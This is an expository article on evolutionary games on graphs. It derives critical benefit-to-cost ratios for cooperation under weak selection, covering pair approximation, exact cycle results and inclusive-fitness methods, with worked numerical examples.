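# Weak selection and critical benefit-to-cost ratios for evolutionary games on graphs

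## The model: donation games on a graph

Evolutionary games on graphs model natural selection among individuals on a fixed network. Each individual occupies a node and plays a game with its neighbours. The more it earns, the more likely it is to leave offspring on a neighbouring node. A cooperator always earns less than a defector would at the same node, so the question is when cooperation can spread.

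Whether selection favors cooperation depends on the ratio of a cooperative act's benefit to its cost. The critical ratio depends on the graph's structure and, less obviously, on whether death comes before or after birth in each update.

### The game and the payoffs

In the donation game, a cooperator pays a cost c to give its partner a benefit b. A defector pays no cost and gives no benefit. The entries below are the payoffs to the player on the left.

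| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | b − c | −c |
| **Defect** | b | 0 |

When b > c > 0, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators earn b − c each and two defectors earn nothing, but each player earns c more by defecting, whatever the other does. Maciejewski, Fu and Hauert (2014), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Populations with Heterogenous Structures*, call this property "equal gains from switching". It makes the donation game much easier to analyze than most two-strategy games, because a player's payoff is what it receives minus what it gives up, with no term for the combination of strategies.

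The population has N individuals, one on each node of a graph. Two individuals are neighbours if an edge joins their nodes, and a node's degree, k, is its number of neighbours. The graph is connected (a path leads from any node to any other), since otherwise no type could take over the whole population. The same edges determine who plays with whom and where offspring can spread, although some authors use a separate graph for each.

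Each individual plays with all its neighbours, and its payoffs are either averaged or accumulated. Suppose m of its k neighbours cooperate. With averaged payoffs, a cooperator earns bm/k − c and a defector earns bm/k. With accumulated payoffs, a cooperator earns bm − kc and a defector earns bm. If every node has the same degree k, accumulated payoffs are k times the averaged ones, and Maciejewski and colleagues point out that the choice then only changes the strength of selection by a factor of k.

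On a graph with unequal degrees, the choice between accumulated and averaged payoffs can reverse who does best. Suppose b = 3 and c = 1, and one cooperator has ten neighbours, five of them cooperators, while another has a single neighbour, who cooperates. With accumulated payoffs, the first earns 5 and the second earns 2. With averaged payoffs, the first earns 0.5 and the second still earns 2. The calculations below use averaged payoffs, as Allen and Nowak (2014) do in *Games on graphs*. Chen, McAvoy and Nowak (2016) use accumulated payoffs in *Fixation probabilities for any configuration of two strategies on regular graphs*.

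### From payoff to offspring

An individual with payoff π has fitness F = 1 + δπ, where δ is the strength of selection. At δ = 0 the game has no effect on reproduction. Some papers define fitness differently, but the differences vanish for small δ. McAvoy and Allen (2019), in *Fixation probabilities in evolutionary dynamics under weak selection*, use exp(δπ), which equals 1 + δπ up to terms in δ². Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006), in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs and social networks*, use 1 − w + wπ, which is (1 − w) times 1 + πw/(1 − w). Only ratios of fitness matter in what follows, so the factor 1 − w drops out and w/(1 − w) corresponds to δ.

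In each time step, at most one individual is replaced by a copy of a neighbour, according to an update rule. Ohtsuki and colleagues compared three such rules. The last column of the table gives the probability that, in one step, a copy of the individual at node i replaces the one at neighbouring node j.

| Rule | What happens in one step | Chance that i takes over j |
|---|---|---|
| Death-birth | A random individual dies, and its neighbours compete for the place in proportion to fitness | 1/N × F of i ÷ total F of j's neighbours |
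| Birth-death | An individual reproduces, with chances in proportion to fitness, and its offspring replaces a random neighbour | F of i ÷ total F of the population × 1/(degree of i) |
| Imitation | A random individual keeps its strategy or copies a neighbour's, in proportion to fitness, its own included | 1/N × F of i ÷ total F of j and its neighbours |

Two of the rules are described in biological terms and the third in social terms, but the mathematics is the same under either interpretation. A death followed by a birth can also represent someone dropping a habit and picking up a neighbour's. Ohtsuki and colleagues note that the three rules give almost the same dynamics in a population without structure. On a graph the dynamics differ, and the table suggests why. Under death-birth updating an individual competes only with the other neighbours of one vacant node, whereas under birth-death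 updating it competes with the entire population to reproduce.

### Fixation, and what "favoured" means

Offspring inherit their parent's type without error, so the population stops changing once everyone cooperates or everyone defects. Any mixed population eventually reaches one of these two states. The fixation probability ρC is the chance that the descendants of a single cooperator, placed on a random node among N − 1 defectors, eventually occupy every node. ρD is the corresponding probability for a single defector among cooperators.

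The baseline for judging whether ρC is large or small is neutral drift, the process at δ = 0, where types have no influence on who replaces whom under any of the three rules. If every node has the same degree, all three rules then amount to the voter model, in which each individual occasionally copies a random neighbour (under imitation it sometimes copies itself, which only slows the process). If degrees differ, the rules differ even without selection, because under death-birth updating a random individual takes a neighbour's type, while under birth-death updating a random individual passes its own type to a neighbour. Under every rule, the whole population eventually descends from just one of the N original individuals. If πᵢ is the probability that this ancestor is the one at node i, the πᵢ add up to 1. A mutant placed at random is at each node with probability 1/N, so its fixation probability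 is the average of the πᵢ, which is 1/N.

The argument holds even if a cooperator's chance of fixing depends on where it starts. On a line of three nodes under death-birth updating, McAvoy and Allen's formula (πᵢ proportional to degree) gives 1/2 for the middle node and 1/4 for each end. Under birth-death updating, πᵢ is proportional to 1/degree, which gives 1/5 for the middle node and 2/5 for each end. The average over the three nodes is 1/3 in both cases. If all nodes have the same degree, every πᵢ is 1/N, so n cooperators fix with probability n/N wherever they start.

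"Selection favours cooperation" has two meanings in this literature. Under the first, which Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues proposed in 2004 in *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*, selection favours a strategy's takeover if its fixation probability exceeds 1/N, the value under neutral drift. Under the second, selection favours cooperation if ρC > ρD, meaning that cooperators replace defectors more readily than defectors replace cooperators. The two criteria agree for the donation game under weak selection, but they can differ for other games. Nowak and colleagues give an example, in an unstructured population, of two strategies that each resist the other once common. In populations of 13 to 52 individuals, both fixation probabilities are below 1/N, so neither strategy meets the first criterion, though one may still meet the second.

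### Weak selection

In principle one can compute ρC exactly. Each node holds a cooperator or a defector, so there are 2ᴺ configurations, and the fixation probabilities from all of them satisfy one system of linear equations. A computer can easily handle the 1,024 configurations for 10 nodes, but 100 nodes have more than 10³⁰. In their review *The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity*, Wang, Li and Szolnoki (2026) note that this growth limits exact calculations at general selection strengths to special structures such as stars.

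Weak selection is the limit δ → 0, in which the game changes reproduction only slightly and first-order effects decide the outcome. Chen and colleagues give the usual biological defence of it: an individual has many traits, and any one of them contributes little to its fitness. The mathematical attraction is plainer. Near δ = 0,

ρC = 1/N + δ × (first-order coefficient) + terms in δ²,

and for small enough δ the sign of the coefficient settles whether ρC lies above or below 1/N, as long as the coefficient is not zero.

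One can get at that coefficient without solving the large system. Take a graph with equal degrees and watch the fraction of cooperators. It starts at 1/N and ends at 1 or 0, so its expected final value is ρC itself. Hence ρC equals 1/N plus the expected changes of all the steps in between. At δ = 0 the expected change is zero in every configuration, since each edge between a cooperator and a defector is as likely to pass one type as the other. With weak selection each configuration x has a small expected change, δ × D(x), and therefore

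ρC ≈ 1/N + δ × Σ T(x) D(x),

where the sum runs over the mixed configurations and T(x) is the expected number of steps that the process spends in x. The useful part is that T(x) can come from neutral drift. Selection does alter the time spent in each configuration, but only by an amount of order δ, and multiplied by δ × D(x) that is a second-order correction. (If degrees differ, the same argument works once each node counts with its weight πᵢ.)

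The sum has 2 to the power N − 2 terms as written. But D(x) is made of products of two factors. One is whether a given node holds a cooperator, and the other is the payoff of some individual nearby, which in the donation game is a plain sum over the types of that individual and its neighbours. D(x) therefore involves the nodes only two at a time, so we only need to know how long each pair of nodes spends with cooperators on both under neutral drift. McAvoy and Allen prove more generally that the first-order coefficient comes from a linear system whose size grows as a power of N, and for a game like this one the power is 2. With 10 nodes there are 45 pairs instead of 1,024 configurations, and with 100 nodes there are 4,950 pairs.

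### Graphs with symmetry

Symmetry cuts the work further, and the early exact results all lean on some form of it.

A graph is regular if every node has the same number of neighbours. It is vertex-transitive if some symmetry, meaning a relabelling of the nodes that preserves all the edges, carries any node to any other. *Evolution of cooperation in a finite homogeneous graph* (Taylor, Day and Wild, 2007) illustrates this with an individual who might have been moved to another node while blindfolded, and who could not tell from the layout of the whole graph whether it had happened. The paper's results use a stronger condition, which it calls bi-transitive. For any two nodes, a single symmetry must swap them, so that two blindfolded individuals could not tell whether they had traded places.

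Four examples satisfy all of these conditions:

- the complete graph, in which everyone neighbours everyone else and k = N − 1, the standard picture of a population without structure;
- the cycle, a ring in which each node has the two nodes beside it as neighbours, so k = 2;
- the square lattice with its opposite edges glued together, where k = 4;
- the Petersen graph, with N = 10 and k = 3.

The Petersen graph is usually drawn as a pentagon around a five-pointed star, with a spoke from each corner to a tip. For calculation, it is easier to label the ten nodes with the pairs of numbers from 1 to 5 (12, 13, ..., 45) and connect two nodes when their labels have no number in common. Node 12 then has the neighbours 34, 35 and 45. Any permutation of the five numbers is a symmetry of the graph, and for any two nodes there is one that swaps them. For example, exchanging 1 with 3 and 2 with 4 swaps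 nodes 12 and 34. Two neighbours never share a neighbour, and two nodes that are not neighbours share exactly one. All neighbouring pairs of nodes are equivalent, as are all non-neighbouring pairs, so the 45 pairs of nodes reduce to two kinds.

Each condition is strictly stronger than the one before. The Frucht graph is regular, since each of its 12 nodes has three neighbours, but it is not vertex-transitive, because its only symmetry leaves every node in place. Taylor and colleagues describe a graph that is vertex-transitive but not bi-transitive. It has two triangles, and each node is also joined to two nodes of the other triangle by edges of unequal weight, so some neighbours count for more than others. A symmetry can swap two nodes in different triangles, but not two nodes in the same triangle.

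*Structural symmetry in evolutionary games* (McAvoy and Hauert, 2015) shows that a lone mutant on a vertex-transitive graph has the same prospects wherever it appears, for any update rule and any strength of selection. It also shows that in the snowdrift game on the Frucht graph, a lone cooperator's fixation probability depends on its starting node, even when selection is weak.

### One death-birth replacement, with numbers

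Suppose cooperators occupy the neighbouring nodes 12 and 34 of the Petersen graph, and defectors occupy the other eight. Let b = 6, c = 1 and δ = 0.01, and suppose the defector on node 35 dies. Its neighbours on nodes 12, 14 and 24 compete to fill the empty node.

The cooperator on 12 has one cooperator among its three neighbours, so it earns 6/3 − 1 = 1 and has fitness 1.01. The defectors on 14 and 24 have only defecting neighbours, so they earn nothing and have fitness 1. A cooperator's offspring therefore fills node 35 with probability 1.01/3.01, or 0.3355, compared with 0.3333 under neutral drift.

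If the cooperator on 34 dies instead, its neighbours are the cooperator on 12, again with fitness 1.01, and the defectors on 15 and 25. Each defector received a benefit from the cooperator that died, so it earned 6/3 = 2 and has fitness 1.02. A cooperator fills the empty place with probability 1.01/3.05, or 0.3311, a little below the neutral value.

Node 35 is one of four defectors in equivalent positions, and node 34 is one of two cooperators in equivalent positions. Each node dies with probability 1/10, so the expected number of cooperators rises by about 0.00045 in this step. For general b and c, the first-order change is δ(8b − 36c)/270, which is positive when b/c exceeds 4.5.

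A lone cooperator is in a worse position. When one of its neighbours dies, the rivals for the vacancy are two steps away from the cooperator and received nothing from it. The cooperator has borne the cost c and they have not. The expected change is −δc/15, which does not depend on b. Under death-birth updating, selection on this graph therefore always works against a lone cooperator, and can make up the loss only once cooperators have neighbours of their own type. Whether it makes up enough depends on how long drift keeps the population in each arrangement, which the weights T(x) measure. On the Petersen graph the gains and losses cancel exactly at b/c = 6, the value that Taylor and colleagues obtained.

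### The critical ratio

Payoffs are sums of multiples of b and c, so the first-order coefficient is too:

ρC = 1/N + δ(Bb − Cc) + terms in δ².

The numbers B and C depend only on the graph and the update rule, and C is positive on any regular graph with more than two nodes. If B is positive, weak selection favours cooperation when b/c exceeds the critical ratio, (b/c)* = C/B. If B is zero, the critical ratio is infinite, and no benefit is large enough for selection to favour cooperation. If B is negative, the ratio is also negative. No positive benefit then makes selection favour cooperation, and selection can instead favour spite, which means bearing a cost to harm another. The problem is to find (b/c)* for a given graph and update rule.

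## 2004 to 2006: weak selection and the rule b/c > k

The study of cooperation on networks began with computer simulations. In 1992 Martin Nowak and Robert May put cooperators and defectors on a square lattice and let each play its neighbours. Then all the players switched at once to whichever strategy had earned the most in their neighbourhood, with no randomness. According to Allen and Nowak, either type could take over, depending on the payoffs, or the two could coexist in patterns that stood still or kept changing.

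Cooperators survived by forming clusters. If each player has eight neighbours, a cooperator inside a solid block earns from eight cooperators, while a defector next to the block's straight edge earns from only three. If defectors earn nothing from one another, the defector must earn more than 8/3 times as much per cooperating neighbour to get a higher total.

The simulations did not yield a formula for when cooperation wins, and it is not obvious what winning means when both types persist. Weak selection removes this ambiguity because one type takes over, so the natural measure of success is how often each type does. Wang and colleagues ran one game on a 100 × 100 lattice at two selection strengths. At 0.1, the two types settled into a persistent mixture. At 0.01, the patterns looked like neutral drift, and one type soon took over.

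### Fixation in a finite population

In 2004, Nowak and colleagues, who proposed comparing ρC with 1/N, studied an unstructured population. Their process is birth-death updating on the complete graph, except that an offspring may replace its own parent, which only slows the process.

In such a population only the number of mutants, i, matters, and it changes by at most one per step. That makes the fixation probability easy to find. Taylor, Fudenberg and colleagues (2004), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Finite Populations*, state the solution, and it takes only a few lines to derive. Let u(i) be the chance that the mutants take over when there are i of them, so that u(0) = 0 and u(N) = 1. Let s(i) be the chance of losing a mutant in the next step divided by the chance of gaining one. Steps that change nothing are irrelevant, so u(i) is an average of u(i+1) and u(i−1), weighted by the chances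 of going up and down. Rearranged, this is

u(i+1) − u(i) = s(i) × [u(i) − u(i−1)].

Each increment is s(i) times the one before it. The first increment is u(1), which is the fixation probability ρ, and all N increments add up to 1. Therefore

ρ = 1 / [1 + s(1) + s(1)s(2) + ... + s(1)s(2)···s(N−1)].

Under neutral drift every s(i) is 1 and ρ = 1/N. Under weak selection s(i) = 1 − δg(i), where g(i) measures the mutants' advantage when there are i of them. To first order in δ,

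ρ ≈ 1/N + (δ/N²) × Σ (N − i) g(i),

with the sum running from i = 1 to N − 1. The weight N − i means that the early stages count most, because g(1) appears in N − 1 of the products and g(N−1) in only one.

Nowak and colleagues applied this to a repeated prisoner's dilemma between "always defect" and tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. Each strategy is the best reply to itself, so in an infinite population tit-for-tat grows only if its share exceeds some threshold x*, and a lone tit-for-tat player cannot spread. In a large finite population, weak selection favours its takeover whenever x* is below 1/3.

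The weights N − i explain this "one-third law". They fall linearly to zero, so the average share of mutants under them is one third. The payoff advantage is also linear in the mutants' share, so the weighted sum has the same sign as the advantage when mutants make up one third of the population. With payoffs of 5 for exploiting a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for being exploited, tit-for-tat needs an average of more than 10.5 rounds per pair in a population of three, 6.75 in a population of four, and 3 in a very large one.

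### Why cooperation loses on the complete graph

Unconditional cooperators in the donation game have no such threshold to cross. If i of the N individuals cooperate, each cooperator earns b(i−1)/(N−1) − c and each defector earns bi/(N−1). The cooperator is behind by c + b/(N−1), whatever i is. The term b/(N−1) is there because nobody plays against itself, so a cooperator always meets one cooperator fewer than a defector does. Hence g(i) = −c − b/(N−1) at every stage, and

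ρC ≈ 1/N − (δ/2N) × [(N−1)c + b].

The bracket is positive for all positive b and c, and it grows with b. The critical ratio is −(N−1), so weak selection can favour only spite, and only if the harm exceeds N − 1 times the cost. With N = 10, b = 6, c = 1 and δ = 0.01, ρC is about 0.0925, compared with 0.1 under neutral drift.

### Pair approximation: how cooperators cluster

In 2006, Ohtsuki and colleagues asked whether other graphs could give a positive critical ratio. On these graphs, the number of cooperators is no longer enough to describe the population, because the cooperators' arrangement also matters, and on most graphs the descendants of one cooperator soon split into scattered groups. Ohtsuki and colleagues used pair approximation, which tracks the arrangement with one additional number.

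Let x be the share of cooperators on a regular graph of degree k, and let q be the chance that a cooperator's neighbour also cooperates. A third quantity, r, is the chance that a defector's neighbour cooperates. It follows from the other two, because the edges between cooperators and defectors are the same edges counted from either end:

x(1 − q) = (1 − x)r.

Beyond pairs, the approximation treats the types of a node's neighbours as independent of one another once the node's own type is known. Ohtsuki and Nowak (2006), in *The Replicator Equation on Graphs*, identify the crucial assumption that a player two steps away affects a node only through the player in between. A defector's k neighbours are then k independent draws, each a cooperator with probability r.

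The next step is to see how q behaves under neutral drift. Two kinds of event change the number of edges between cooperators.

- A defector dies and a neighbouring cooperator's offspring takes its place. The new cooperator has its parent as a cooperating neighbour, and each of its other k − 1 neighbours cooperates with chance r. The number of such edges rises by 1 + (k−1)r on average.
- A cooperator dies and a neighbouring defector's offspring takes its place. The parent is a defector, and each of the other k − 1 neighbours cooperates with chance q. The number of such edges falls by (k−1)q on average.

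Without selection both events are equally likely, since the chances are (1−x)r and x(1−q) per step. The gains and losses balance when 1 + (k−1)r = (k−1)q, or

q − r = 1/(k−1).

Together with the edge count, this gives

q = (k−2)x/(k−1) + 1/(k−1) and r = (k−2)x/(k−1).

So even when cooperators are very rare, a cooperator's neighbour cooperates with probability 1/(k−1), which is one half on a graph with k = 3. Ohtsuki, Pacheco and Nowak (2007), in *Evolutionary graph theory*, interpret the formula to mean that two neighbours share a common ancestor with probability 1/(k−1), and that otherwise the neighbour is like a random member of the population.

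The calculation relies on q reaching this balance before x has moved far, which is reasonable when N is large. Drift alone brings q close to its balance within a number of steps proportional to N, but needs on the order of N² steps to carry x across its range. Selection moves x only at a rate proportional to δ. Substituting the balanced value of q leaves a process in x alone.

### From clustering to b/c > k

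Take a cooperator and a defector that compete for an empty node under death-birth updating. The individual that died gave the same benefit, or none, to both, so only their other k − 1 neighbours make a difference. The cooperator collects b(k−1)q/k from these and pays c, while the defector collects b(k−1)r/k. Since (k−1)(q−r) = 1, the cooperator has on average exactly one more cooperating neighbour than its rival, and its lead is

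b(k−1)(q−r)/k − c = b/k − c.

Cooperators have a payoff advantage over defectors if b/c > k, and the size of this advantage does not depend on how common cooperators are. The rest of the derivation confirms that this advantage determines whether selection favors the fixation of cooperation.

Suppose the empty node has m cooperators and k − m defectors as neighbours. To first order, a cooperator's offspring fills it with probability

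m/k + δ × [m(k−m)/k²] × (b/k − c).

Averaging over the possible values of m, and over whether the individual that died was a cooperator or a defector, gives the mean and variance of the change in x per step:

mean = (δ/N) × [(k−2)/(k−1)] × x(1−x) × (b/k − c)

variance = (2/N²) × [(k−2)/(k−1)] × x(1−x)

The diffusion approximation now treats x as a quantity that varies continuously. Let φ(y) be the chance that cooperators take over from an initial share y. On average φ cannot change from one step to the next, since it is already the probability of the final outcome, and this requires

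mean × φ′ + ½ × variance × φ″ = 0.

The factors (k−2)/(k−1) and x(1−x) cancel, leaving φ″ = −Sφ′ with the constant S = Nδ(b/k − c). The solution with φ(0) = 0 and φ(1) = 1 is

φ(y) = (1 − e^(−Sy)) / (1 − e^(−S)).

A single cooperator starts from y = 1/N. For small δ and large N this gives

ρC ≈ 1/N + (δ/2)(b/k − c).

For a single defector, the correction has the opposite sign. So ρC > 1/N > ρD if b/c > k, and both inequalities reverse if b/c < k.

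A lone cooperator on the Petersen graph is behind by c however large b is, but the formula gives it a lead of b/3 − c because the derivation treats the clusters as already in place. The approximation leaves out the early steps before clusters form, which matter little in a large population but a great deal in a population of ten.

### Imitation and birth-death updating

The neutral balance of q is the same under the other two update rules, but different individuals compete.

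Under birth-death updating, a cooperator and a defector joined by an edge compete to replace each other. The cooperator again has one more cooperator among its k − 1 other neighbours than the defector has among its own. But the defector also has the cooperator itself as a neighbour, so both receive the same benefits. The cooperator is behind by c, and no ratio b/c is high enough for selection to favour cooperation.

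Imitation updating combines both kinds of contest, because the individual that reconsiders its strategy competes with its neighbours to decide what it will do next. Consider one edge between a cooperator and a defector, and suppose either end may reconsider. If the defector does, its cooperating neighbour competes against (k−1)(1−r) other defectors on average. If the cooperator does, its defecting neighbour competes against (k−1)q other cooperators. Together that makes (k−1)(1 + q − r) = k contests between individuals two steps apart, in each of which the cooperator leads by b/k − c. There are also two contests against the individual that is reconsidering, one at each end, and in each of these the cooperator is behind by c. The total is

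k(b/k − c) − 2c = b − (k+2)c,

so cooperation needs b/c > k + 2.

Ohtsuki and colleagues also explain this result by treating imitation as death-birth updating on a graph in which every node has a loop to itself. A loop has two ends at its node, so it raises the degree from k to k + 2. The rule that b/c must exceed the degree then holds for both kinds of updating.

They also point out that b/c > k resembles Hamilton's rule from kin selection theory, by which selection favours an altruistic act if b/c exceeds 1 divided by the relatedness of the two individuals. Here 1/k corresponds to relatedness, so having fewer neighbours has the same effect as being more closely related.

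### Assumptions and simulations

The derivation assumes a regular graph with k of at least 3, a population much larger than k, and no loops. A loop would make a node's neighbours depend on each other by a second route. Strictly, only an infinite tree meets the no-loop condition. A random regular graph, in which every node has k edges but the connections are otherwise random, comes close because its loops grow longer as N increases. Lattices do not come close, and a triangular lattice has loops of three edges, the shortest possible.

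Ohtsuki and colleagues therefore tested the rule by simulation on five families of graphs: cycles with each node joined to its k/2 nearest neighbours on either side, two-dimensional lattices, random regular graphs, random graphs with average degree k, and scale-free networks, where a few nodes have very many neighbours. The populations had 100 or 500 individuals, k ranged from 2 to 10, and the selection strength was 0.01, applied to accumulated payoffs. Each run began with one cooperator at a random node and ended when one type had taken over. They estimated each fixation probability from a million runs and drew a new network every thousand runs so that no single network could distort the result. With a million runs, a probability near 0.01 can be estimated to within about 0.0001, which is precise enough to find where the fixation probability crosses 1/N.

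The crossing points lay close to b/c = k but somewhat above it, so in these simulations b/c > k was necessary but not quite sufficient for cooperation. The gap was smaller for 500 individuals than for 100, and largest for the irregular graphs with an average degree of 10. The rule fitted scale-free networks slightly less well than random graphs. The derivation does not cover irregular graphs, so the agreement there is only empirical.

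Much of the gap on regular graphs comes from finite population size. Under the exact condition that Taylor, Day and Wild found a year later, the critical ratio for k = 10 is 12.25 when N = 100 and about 10.4 when N = 500. For k = 4, the ratios are 4.26 and 4.05. On the Petersen graph, the simple rule gives 3 but the true value is 6, because N = 10 is not much larger than k = 3.

Loops matter less to the rule than its derivation suggests. Allen and Nowak describe pair approximation as inexact in general, but its rule agrees with the later exact results, including Chen's proof for every regular graph, with or without triangles. This agreement is specific to games between pairs. In public goods games, where whole neighbourhoods play together, Wang and colleagues note that the exact critical value depends on the number of triangles in the graph, a dependence that pair approximation misses.

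In the donation game, the ratio of mean to variance in the diffusion equation is constant, so the sign of S decides the outcome for any Nδ, provided δ itself is small. For most games that ratio depends on x, and the solution then requires Nδ to be small, which is a severe restriction in a large population. Ohtsuki, Pacheco and Nowak checked the donation game result on random regular graphs with 100 and 500 individuals at a selection strength of 0.1, so Nδ was 10 and 50. They ran 15 million simulations for each set of parameters and found excellent agreement with the predicted thresholds.

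In 1998, van Baalen and Rand had implicitly shown, in a model with empty sites, that without migration a few cooperators can invade a population of defectors if b/c > k²/(k−1). For k = 4 this threshold is 5.33, compared with 4 under the rule b/c > k. Ohtsuki and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that invasion concerns only whether rare cooperators increase, whereas a fixation probability covers the whole course of events until the last defector dies.

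### The cycle, solved exactly

On the cycle, where k = 2, pair approximation breaks down because the formula for q gives 1, and the mean and variance of the change in x become zero. But the cycle is simple enough that *Evolutionary games on cycles* (Ohtsuki and Nowak, 2006) solves it exactly. The descendants of one cooperator always form a single unbroken block, so the number of cooperators, i, describes the population completely. The formula for ρ from the unstructured population therefore applies, with s(i) now the chance that the block shrinks divided by the chance that it grows.

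Under death-birth updating, two neighbors compete for each empty node. If the cooperator's payoff exceeds the defector's by L, the cooperator wins with probability ½(1 + δL/2). The case considered here uses averaged payoffs and a block of at least three cooperators with at least three defectors outside it.

The block of cooperators grows if a defector next to it dies and the cooperator at the end of the block fills the empty place. That cooperator has one cooperating neighbour and earns b/2 − c, while its rival, the next defector along, earns nothing.

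The block shrinks if the cooperator at its end dies and the adjacent defector takes its place. The defector earns b/2 from the cooperator that died. The next cooperator inside the block, which competes for the same place, has two cooperating neighbours and earns b − c, so it again leads by b/2 − c.

The chance of shrinking divided by the chance of growing is therefore 1 − δ(b/2 − c), and g(i) = b/2 − c. In general, g(i) is half the sum of the two leads.

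Very short blocks do worse. When one of two cooperators dies, the survivor has no other cooperating neighbour. It earns b/2 − c and the competing defector earns b/2, so it is behind by c, and g(2) is half of −c + (b/2 − c), or b/4 − c. A lone cooperator that dies is always replaced by a defector, and when a neighbour dies the cooperator is behind by c, so g(1) = −c/2. The same calculation for the last one or two defectors gives the same values.

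| Number of cooperators, i | g(i) |
|---|---|
| 1 or N−1 | −c/2 |
| 2 or N−2 | b/4 − c |
| 3 to N−3 | b/2 − c |

The table applies to cycles of at least six nodes. Because g(i) = g(N−i), the weights N − i in the formula for ρ average out to N/2, and

ρC ≈ 1/N + (δ/2N) × Σ g(i).

The sum has two terms of −c/2, two of b/4 − c and N − 5 of b/2 − c, which add up to (N−4)b/2 − (N−2)c. Weak selection favours cooperation if this is positive:

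b/c > 2(N−2)/(N−4).

The critical ratio is 4 for a cycle of six nodes, 2.67 for ten and 2.04 for a hundred, and it approaches k = 2 as N grows. The excess over 2 comes entirely from the first two and last two stages, whose share of the sum shrinks as the cycle gets longer. For large N the formula for ρC becomes 1/N + (δ/2)(b/2 − c). Pair approximation would give the same formula if one put k = 2 into its final result.

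With b = 6, c = 1 and δ = 0.01, a lone cooperator on a ten-node cycle takes over with probability about 0.105. On the Petersen graph, which also has ten nodes, selection has no first-order effect and the probability stays at 0.1. On the ten-node complete graph, the probability is 0.0925.

For imitation updating on a ring, Ohtsuki and Nowak found the condition b/c > 4 + 18/(N−6), which applies only when N > 6. The critical ratio is 8.5 on ten nodes and approaches k + 2 = 4 for large N. Under birth-death updating, only the two individuals on either side of a boundary matter, and a lone cooperator's fixation probability ρC is the same as on the complete graph to first order in weak selection.

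Ohtsuki and Nowak also treated strong selection, where fitness equals payoff, for games in which all payoffs are positive. In one of their examples, a cooperator gets 10 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector, while a defector gets 11 and 2. This is the donation game with b = 9 and c = 1, plus a fixed income of 2 per encounter. In a large population, under both death-birth and imitation updating, ρC exceeds 1/N and ρD is below it, whether selection is weak or strong.

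They regarded the cycle as the structure most favourable to cooperation and b/c > 2 as a minimum requirement for any population. That is correct for unweighted regular graphs, since a connected one with more than two nodes has degree at least 2. But the threshold can be lower when some edges carry more weight than others, and Allen and Nowak give a weighted graph for which it is 9/5 in a large population.

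## 2007: Taylor, Day and Wild's exact condition for finite symmetric graphs

The rule b/c > k came from an estimate of how strongly cooperators cluster. The biologist W. D. Hamilton had already suggested in 1964 that clustering would favour altruism in "viscous" populations, where offspring settle close to their parents. Neighbours in these populations tend to be relatives, so much of an altruist's help would go to individuals carrying copies of its own genes.

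But offspring that settle nearby also compete with one another for the same places. In 1992 Wilson, Pollock and Dugatkin simulated females on a grid whose offspring dispersed locally, and the two effects appeared to cancel. Altruism spread only if it gave the altruist a net direct benefit, whatever the dispersal rate.

### Relatives as competitors

Peter Taylor's *Altruism in viscous populations* (1992) shows how the cancellation arises in a population divided into many patches, each with room for n breeding females. An altruistic act costs the actor c offspring and creates b offspring, shared equally among the n females on the patch, including the actor. Then all the mothers die. Each offspring stays on its patch with probability s and otherwise moves to a distant one, and the offspring on each patch then compete for its n places.

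To judge the act, Taylor counted every offspring it creates or destroys, weighted by its relatedness to the actor. Let R be the average relatedness between a female and the offspring born on her patch, her own among them. The act destroys c offspring with relatedness 1 and creates b with relatedness R. The b − c extra offspring stay with probability s and so displace s(b − c) others in the competition for places. A displaced offspring was itself born on the patch with probability s, so its relatedness averages sR. The total is

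−c + bR − s²(b − c)R.

R also depends on s. Two offspring born on the same patch have the same mother with probability 1/n. If they have different mothers, they are related only if both mothers were born there, which has probability s². Hence

R = 1/n + [(n−1)/n] × s²R.

Combining the two equations shows that altruism spreads when b/n > c, a condition that does not depend on s. The actor's own share of the benefit must exceed the cost, just as it would among strangers. With four females per patch, raising s from 0.5 to 0.9 increases R from 0.31 to 0.64, but b/c must exceed 4 in both cases.

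In a companion paper, *Inclusive fitness in a homogeneous environment*, Taylor found the same result for plants on a lattice that scatter seeds in any fixed pattern. He distinguished "genetic closeness", which encourages altruism, from "competitive closeness", which discourages it, and proved that the two effects cancel exactly if all sites are alike and the environment cannot expand to hold extra offspring.

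Taylor noted that the balance can fail if the environment has room for growth, or if pollen and ovules travel differently. It can also fail if individuals help one another just before they disperse. The more recent *Population viscosity promotes altruism under density-dependent dispersal* lists later models in which it fails, for example because relatives disperse together. Whitlock (2011) argues that exact cancellation requires restrictive conditions and that altruism can evolve wherever the effective population size (the size of an idealised population with the same amount of genetic drift) is below the actual size, as it commonly is.

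### Inclusive fitness on a graph

In 2007 Taylor returned to the problem with Troy Day and Geoff Wild, this time for a finite graph on which one individual dies at a time. They gave each pair of nodes two weights. The dispersal weight d(i,j) sets how readily an offspring from i takes over j, and the interaction weight e(i,j) is the chance that i plays with j. Both kinds of weight are symmetric, add up to 1 at every node, and are zero between a node and itself. On an unweighted regular graph of degree k whose members play with their neighbours, both weights are 1/k along every edge. Having separate weights lets the model cover populations in which individuals play with some neighbours and compete with others.

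In this literature, F = 1 + δπ is called fecundity. Fitness is the expected number of copies of an individual after one step, counting the individual itself if it survives. Fecundity raises fitness only through competition for places on the graph, and the update rule determines which individuals compete. For brevity, b and c below include the factor δ, so both are small.

The inclusive fitness effect of cooperating is the sum of the changes that one cooperator makes to the fitness of individuals in the population, including itself, each multiplied by the cooperator's relatedness to the individual affected. Rousset and Billiard had shown in 2000, for a model of finite populations, that to first order this sum is positive exactly when ρC > ρD. Relatedness, like the times T(x), can be calculated from neutral drift alone.

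### Identity by descent

Two individuals are identical by descent if they inherited their type from a common ancestor without mutation. Let G(i,k) be the probability that the individuals on nodes i and k are identical by descent. Without mutation, every G(i,k) would eventually reach 1, so Taylor and colleagues let each birth produce a new type with a small probability μ.

G(i,k) can change only when a newborn lands on i or on k. Under neutral drift, both birth-death and death-birth updating fill every node equally often, and the newborn on i has its parent on j with probability d(i,j). At equilibrium the expected change is zero, which gives, for i and k different,

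2G(i,k) = (1 − μ) × [Σ d(i,j)G(j,k) + Σ d(k,j)G(j,i)],

with both sums running over all nodes j. One sum is the average identity of k with the neighbours of i, and the other is the average identity of i with the neighbours of k.

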